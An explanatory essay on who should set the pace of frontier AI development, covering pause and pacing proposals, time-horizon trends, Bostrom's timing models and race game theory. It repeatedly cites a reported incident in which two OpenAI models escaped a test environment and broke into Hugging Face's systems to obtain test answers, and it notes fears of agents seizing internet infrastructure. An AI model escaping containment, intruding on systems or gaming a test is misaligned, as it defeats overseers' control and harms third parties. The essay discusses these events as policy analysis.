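# Who should decide how fast advanced AI is developed? Proposals for collective limits and their critics

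## What does it mean to limit the pace of AI development, and who sets it now?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems gain new abilities. A few companies largely set it now, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers some way behind. Since 2023 a growing number of people, many of them now inside those companies, have argued that the decision should be collective. They disagree about who should make it (the companies jointly, legislatures, an international body or the public) and about what exactly to slow down.

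A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier company is one that trains such models. The frontier moves as models improve. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in March 2023, defined the frontier at the time but is now far behind it.

### What sets the speed

A company trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It depends on how many chips the company uses, how fast they are, how long they run and how much of that time they spend on useful work. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that do useful work 40 per cent of the time, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

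Chips are therefore one constraint, and a very expensive one. Algorithms, meaning the methods of training, are another, because they determine how much ability a company gets from each FLOP. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Researchers need chips to find such methods, since they have to test most ideas in trial runs.

AI models now do part of the researchers' work. If their share keeps rising, the end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people do less and less of the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a rare outside look at how far this has gone. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up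 the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Still, if METR is even roughly right, a rule that covered only training compute would miss a good part of what is speeding up AI development.

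The usual measure of the pace of AI development is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to AI models and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

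*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The trend has steepened. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023.

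The 3.6-month doubling time is a good measure of progress on clean, checkable tasks but probably a poor guide to how fast AI is taking over whole jobs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though the horizons could shift by a factor of two or more. A more serious doubt is that real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and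 October than the extrapolations predict.

The rate of progress matters for anyone who proposes a limit in months. If the current rate held, task length would slightly more than triple in six months. At the older rate, which doubled task length every 196 days, it would have slightly less than doubled.

### What a limit could apply to, and in what form

A limit could apply to training, to a company's internal use of its own models for AI research, to release, or to the chips and data centres all three depend on. A rule on training applies before a dangerous ability exists, but it does not cover models that companies have already trained.

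Internal use is the part outsiders see least. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He stresses that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and run them with vastly more compute than any customer has. A rule on release does not limit this internal use, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Release rules are irreplaceable only for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters the developer publishes), because nobody can recall the parameters afterwards.

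Limits on chips and data centres work more slowly, since they restrict what companies can train in later years but leave existing machines running. They are also a political issue in their own right. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was entering the mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives.

Most of the public confusion is about the form of the limit, because people call almost any form a "pause". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, issued two of the best-known demands, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Employees of frontier companies issued a third, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI has also made a promise, which Nolan (2026)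 describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Capabilities keep growing, but deliberately more slowly | The employees' statement of July 2026, which requests the tools for this without requesting their use yet (Mowshowitz) |
| Pause | A temporary stop to some defined kind of development | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 (Future of Life Institute) |
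| Cap | A ceiling on some quantity, or on how fast it grows | OpenAI's earlier suggestion that the most advanced projects agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, which the 2023 letter quotes (Future of Life Institute) |
| Prohibition | A stop with no end date, lifted only if stated conditions are met | No development of superintelligence before scientific consensus on safety and public support (Future of Life Institute) |
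| Conditional stop | Development continues unless a stated danger appears | OpenAI's pledge to pause development at "critical" risk until it has better controls (Nolan) |

A prohibition and a conditional stop differ mainly in the burden of proof. A prohibition halts work until someone shows that it is safe, while a conditional stop lets work continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. There is little evidence either way about systems that nobody has built yet, so the choice of default may well decide whether work continues. Both policies also need someone with the authority to declare that the condition has been met.

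### How the demand moved from outsiders to insiders

The 2023 letter came mostly from people who did not run frontier companies. They asked every AI lab for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This was narrower than many critics assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the organisers did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of compute, and the letter's response was "We agree. That point is now."

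More than 30,000 people signed the open letter, according to the newspaper Dawn. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* reports that AI companies kept accelerating and spent vast sums on infrastructure. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, went on to found a competitor, xAI. Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement acknowledging that AI could cause human extinction, but it did not call for a stop.

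On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement that dropped the fixed period and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the result kept under control, and until the public firmly supported the work. The second condition gives the public something close to a veto, at least on paper, though the statement does not specify how to measure either condition. The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* adds five Nobel laureates and puts the total at more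 than 50,000.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of the AI model and data host Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a limit on releases alone would not have covered it.

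"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, on 28 July. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that Washington back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not specify a threshold at which pacing should begin, a rate, or an institution that would decide. Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later, and a third party to support it.

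A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Within days Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. The seniority of some signatories is more striking than the total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories are a small share of all staff. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the early signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

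Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was not a staff revolt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported. The signatories did not agree on whether a slowdown is needed. Among those from OpenAI, Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, Leo Gao thought survival depends on it, and Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. All three could sign because the statement asks only for the means to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, attacked this vagueness and called the text "softpedaling". Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the names it brought in. The vagueness also lets supporters read their own policies into the text. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing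 the Frontier" Petition* (2026), the congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it while calling for mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested.

### Who decides now

For now, AI company executives choose which models to train, when to release them and how much compute to spend on research. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and in November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside either company had to approve these decisions or could have prevented their reversal.

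OpenAI also judges for itself whether its conditional promise to stop applies. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach may have crossed the company's own "critical" threshold, but at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Boards can in principle overrule or dismiss executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted. Investors seldom choose release dates, but they pay for the chips and expect growth in return. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, which gives many people who have never thought about AI policy a financial interest in rapid development.

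Governments have a limited effect on the pace of AI development, and so far they have mostly intervened in the release of models. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency. The companies had already trained the models by then, and the accord that companies signed with the White House that September is voluntary.

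Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that OpenAI has said democratic processes should settle the pace of progress. Wolfe agreed, and added that such decisions are impossible while the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. The companies still decide whether to release much of that information. When METR studied Anthropic, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

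## What would slower development gain, and what would it cost?

Slower development gives people more time to prepare for powerful AI, but it also postpones any good the AI would do. The value of that time depends on what people can do with it, which is why Amodei can think a pause would have been pointless in 2023 and still want a slowdown now.

### What people would do with the time

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this research had little to work on in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine". If slowing down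 gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His urgency comes partly from the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

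Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement, describes the work more specifically in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Thomas asks for time to build stronger mechanisms for controlling AI systems, investigate individual incidents in depth, automate alignment research and prepare society for engineered diseases. Thomas also wants much better interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI. He thought recent breakthroughs had put interpretability on the right track, but that AI as a whole was well ahead of it.

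AI can speed up some of this work, such as running experiments on models, but other parts stay slow. Thomas wants outside auditors to get plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, which they can only get by doing audits. Legislatures and public debate are slower still. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. AI models, meanwhile, had needed only four years to learn to program well.

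The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that AI development used to have natural buffers because humans work slowly. Months passed between models, and researchers used that time to probe new abilities, design tests and harden their systems. Hammond expects automated AI research to compress several months of progress into a day or less. METR's latest figure, a doubling every 3.6 months in the length of tasks AI can complete, is far slower than that. But the argument for deliberate buffers doesn't depend on such extreme speed, because a three-month audit would end too late if the next model arrived in two months.

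### Was 2023 too early?

People who wanted a pause in 2023 had an answer to Amodei's question about what to do with the time. *We're Not Ready* (2023) concludes, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". It puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent, and says that adequate protection would require information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs that might take decades.

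The case for extra time is stronger for security than for alignment experiments. A company can start protecting its systems against theft before it has a dangerous model, and three more years of that work would be useful today. The same goes for training auditors and writing laws. But Amodei seems right that researchers could not have learned much from experiments on the models of 2023 about how a capable agent deceives or cheats.

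A defender of the 2023 letter raised a different worry in the forum thread *The point is that advocating for a "pause" is nebulous and non-actionable*. Companies were proposing to continue development until tests showed danger, which the defender argued would work only if there were a substantial period in which models were capable enough to fail the tests but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that such a period exists, since it was alarming and nobody was hurt, but it is weak evidence of how long the period lasts.

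None of this makes a strong case for a six-month pause in particular. Information security that takes years to build would have barely been started when the pause ended. People may also decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would help more.

### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes that last worry in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. His main concern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), though, is the people who would die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Amodei also feels this urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects that AI could cure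 most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

The full 62 million is an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, because it assumes that superintelligence works and cures nearly everything. During a slowdown at the frontier, doctors and biologists could still use the models they already have. Many supporters of pacing also want something milder than a freeze. Dean Ball, for example, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

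Delay would also reduce economic output. If AI raised economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, a one-year delay would leave output about 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been in every later year, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

Slower development also leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

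Slower development also risks letting careless developers gain ground on careful ones. Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full stop, apart from AI's benefits, is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Amodei concedes how hard it would be to get China's cooperation. *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that a national pause described as a stop-gap would not necessarily lead to a global one. If a less careful developer takes the lead during a slowdown, the delay could raise the chance of catastrophe instead of lowering it. This risk depends much more on who takes part than on how long the delay lasts.

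### Do chips and ideas pile up during a pause?

The overhang objection is that a pause could end in a large, sudden jump in AI capabilities. If chips and training methods keep improving while companies are barred from using them for large models, the first models trained after the pause will benefit from all those improvements at once. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

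The objection works well against a limit on training and rather badly against a limit on chips. To see why, suppose that companies normally quadruple their computing power each year, and that better methods triple what each FLOP achieves. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

If a two-year ceiling limited the size of training runs but not chip purchases or research, companies would end it with 16 times the computing power and methods nine times as efficient. They could then train a model with 144 times the effective compute of the last one, which is no more than they would have reached without the ceiling. But they would get there in one step, so safety researchers would never see the models in between. If dangerous abilities would have emerged only after the ceiling's end date anyway, the ceiling might not delay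 them at all.

In practice the jump would probably be smaller. Companies have less reason to buy chips they can't use for better models, and researchers can't fully test a method for large runs without doing large runs. Regulators could also lift the ceiling gradually. If they tripled it every three months, the 144-fold increase would take about a year. But companies could use the idle chips to run existing models as AI researchers. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that this could make methods improve faster during the ceiling than before it.

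If a limit on chips holds computing power constant while training and research continue, companies use each better method as soon as they find it, and effective compute grows threefold a year instead of twelvefold. A thousandfold increase then takes 6.3 years instead of 2.8. When the limit ends, companies have no unused chips to add unless manufacturers have stockpiled them, and building new ones takes time. A very long limit is risky because methods might improve so much that people could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, which no one could then control.

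A limit on research, for example on using the newest models to design their successors, lets companies keep training with all their chips, so unused hardware does not pile up. Untested ideas still would, and nobody knows how large a burst of progress they would cause once the limit ended. AI systems might work through a two-year backlog in months. Anthropic has begun a very small version of this limit. It will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Two weeks is too short for a backlog to matter, and probably too short to gain much.

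### When does waiting stop being worth it?

An extra year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe but gives up some share of the value of success. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk is larger than the share of value lost.

Say the risk is 20 per cent and a year's delay costs 2.5 per cent of the value. Launching a superintelligent system now is worth 80 per cent of a certain success. If a year of safety work would bring the risk down to 15 per cent, launching then is worth 0.85 × 0.975, or about 83 per cent, so it is better to wait. If the work would only bring the risk down to 19 per cent, the result is 79 per cent and waiting does harm. The break-even point is a fall of about two percentage points. (It is slightly below 2.5 because a launch that fails has no value for delay to reduce.)

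Bostrom's basic model applies this rule to the life expectancy of people now alive. It assumes that:

- Each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before superintelligence (m₀) and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful launch (m₁), roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old.
- A failed launch kills everyone.
- The risk of failure starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g).

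The delay that maximises expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
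| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the work is soon done in the first case and waiting achieves little in the second. The conclusion about slow progress is hard to accept. If there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, and safety improves by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch today. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, since even a small chance of 1,400 years outweighs a certain 40. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the cut-off drops to 33 per cent.

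The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom puts the yearly loss at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, because average remaining life expectancy is 40 years. But the 62 million people who die each year are less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people's deaths are decades away. If the formula uses 0.8 per cent and risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the launch point drops from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The true figure is somewhat higher, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. A starting risk of 20 per cent would then justify waiting for years rather than eight months.

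Later versions of the model let the speed of safety work vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress before a superintelligent system exists, very rapid progress once researchers can study the system itself, and diminishing returns after that. If so, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pattern supports Amodei's view that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but it also suggests that extra time would be even more useful once the system exists.

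The case for pausing after a system is built but before it is launched depends on a model in which the system can cause a catastrophe only at launch. The Hugging Face breach, however, involved an unreleased prototype during a test. If a superintelligent system could escape in the same way, the pause would have to come before anyone finished building it.

In another version, nobody knows the risk at the start, but periodic tests give some information about it. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes four tests out of five, so one pass doesn't show much, but repeated failures do. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

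In Charles Jones's 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, people who are already rich gain little from more growth but still risk their lives. The planner tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

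### Whose interests count?

Under the same rule, how far the risk must fall to justify waiting depends on a person's own chance of dying. If the risk of catastrophe is again 20 per cent, a healthy 20-year-old, who has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, gains from waiting if that risk falls by even a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year needs a fall of around nine points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. This reasoning leaves out what people want for others. A grandmother may well prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom notes that they may want an earlier launch for hers.

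Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That implies a loss of about one part in a billion for each year of delay, compared with one part in 40 in the new model. On that view, almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting, provided the delay doesn't increase other existential risks or become permanent.

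Bostrom meant to include this perspective in his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but left it out for length, according to his note to the forum edition. In a reply to readers, he says he would not call the narrower view correct or endorse it all things considered. His short waiting times therefore depend on a moral assumption that he doesn't fully hold.

### How fast would the risk fall?

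Much of the dispute between those who want a slowdown and those who want a stop is about how fast safety progresses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years, rather than a year or two, to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation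 to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and "you need to stop the car".

If the risk is 20 per cent and "very small" means 1 per cent, safety work would have to cut the risk by 78 per cent a year to get there in two years. At 50 per cent a year it would take a little over four years, and at 10 per cent about 28. No one has measured the actual rate, and there is no agreed way to do so. At 10 per cent a year, Amodei's year or two could still be well worth having, but it would leave most of the risk in place.

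How much a delay reduces risk also depends on how much work goes into safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs existential risk against faster growth, finds that society invests far too little in AI safety even on fairly conservative assumptions. More spending could lower the risk without any delay. Conversely, a company that spends an extra year on new products has the drawbacks of delay but gains little safety. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to alignment and safety. Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks it would obviously be hard to define what counts.

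## Why would companies and countries not slow down on their own?

A company can believe that slower development would be better for everyone, itself included, and still have a reason to race. If it slows down alone, its rivals carry on, so most of the danger remains and it loses some customers and staff to them. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem of this kind.

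### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, with A's value first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down. Promises don't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would slow down.

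A penalty can help. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and a company that races has a probability p of being caught by an inspector and losing F. Racing is now worth 4 − pF if the other company slows and 2 − pF if it races, while slowing is still worth 3 and 1. Slowing is therefore the best reply, whatever the other company does, once pF is greater than 1. If the inspector catches half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2. If only one in ten is caught, it has to be more than 10, so weak detection requires very harsh penalties.

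Companies that face the same choice repeatedly may not need an inspector. Each can slow down for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing on average if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent. This works only if each company can see what the other did. It can also fail if one round might be the last, for example if recursive self-improvement puts one company so far ahead that the other can't retaliate.

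### How rivals wear down each other's precautions

Real companies can also cut their precautions a little at a time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. The model has four other quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and µ.
- **Safety (s)** runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete safety. Each team chooses its own.
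- **The importance of skill (µ)** is high if skill mostly decides the race, and low if a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

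When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the range of possible capabilities. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that number is above 1.

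In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. With e and µ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

Knowledge makes things worse. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
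|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If every team knows where the others stand, the leader always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by the enmity between teams (e). A leader that is 0.1 ahead at full enmity (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. Today's frontier companies can test one another's public models, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

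There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

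Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries or joint projects, and reducing the number of teams through mergers, though antitrust law may hinder these. Their percentages come from a model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face breach is a small reason to doubt the second assumption, because it involved an unreleased prototype.

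### What makes cooperation likelier?

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked for ways out of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, which fit the two-company table well:

- **High trust:** the company expects others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** joint restraint is worth more (the 3 in the table).
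- **Low exposure:** a company that slows down alone loses less (the 1).
- **Low advantage:** a company that races alone gains less (the 4).
- **Shared downside:** a race by everyone is worse for everyone (the 2).

In the original table, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference. Trust can become decisive if the payoffs change. Suppose that any race, by one company or both, carries a risk of catastrophe that lowers each company's average payoff by 1.5. Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, with 0.5 instead of −0.5. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. A does better on average by slowing down if the chance that B will slow down is more than two in three.

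*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The difference matters for policy because a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties, while reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt. To provide reassurance, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures, so that competitors could trust a company that says it is holding back. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that knowing too much about rivals' progress is dangerous, such audits should ideally show that a company is holding back without showing how far ahead it is.

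A company may also race because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, and every company can believe this about itself. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates the reasoning with made-up odds. If Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of getting AI right in a hurry and anyone else has 60 per cent, then stopping alone would worsen the odds for the world as well as for Anthropic.

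Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

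### Do countries face the same choice?

Countries compete for security as well as money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps going, so both end up with the minimum level of safety. But the formula has no term for catastrophe. It assumes that governments fear defeat by a rival, which could come soon, more than an accident that might come later, and the pessimistic result more or less follows from that assumption.

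*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the missing cost and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. The aim is to find the cost at which pausing starts to serve a state's own interest. The 1.5 in the earlier example works in the same way, since a high enough cost turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a second racer added more than 1 further point of danger, pausing would be the best choice even against a rival that raced.

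The harm leaders expect from losing control of AI may therefore matter more than the actual harm. If a government thinks loss of control is not a real risk, it has no reason to hold back, even if it signs a treaty. If it takes the danger seriously but doubts that its rival does, it needs evidence of what the rival believes. This is one reason Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious.

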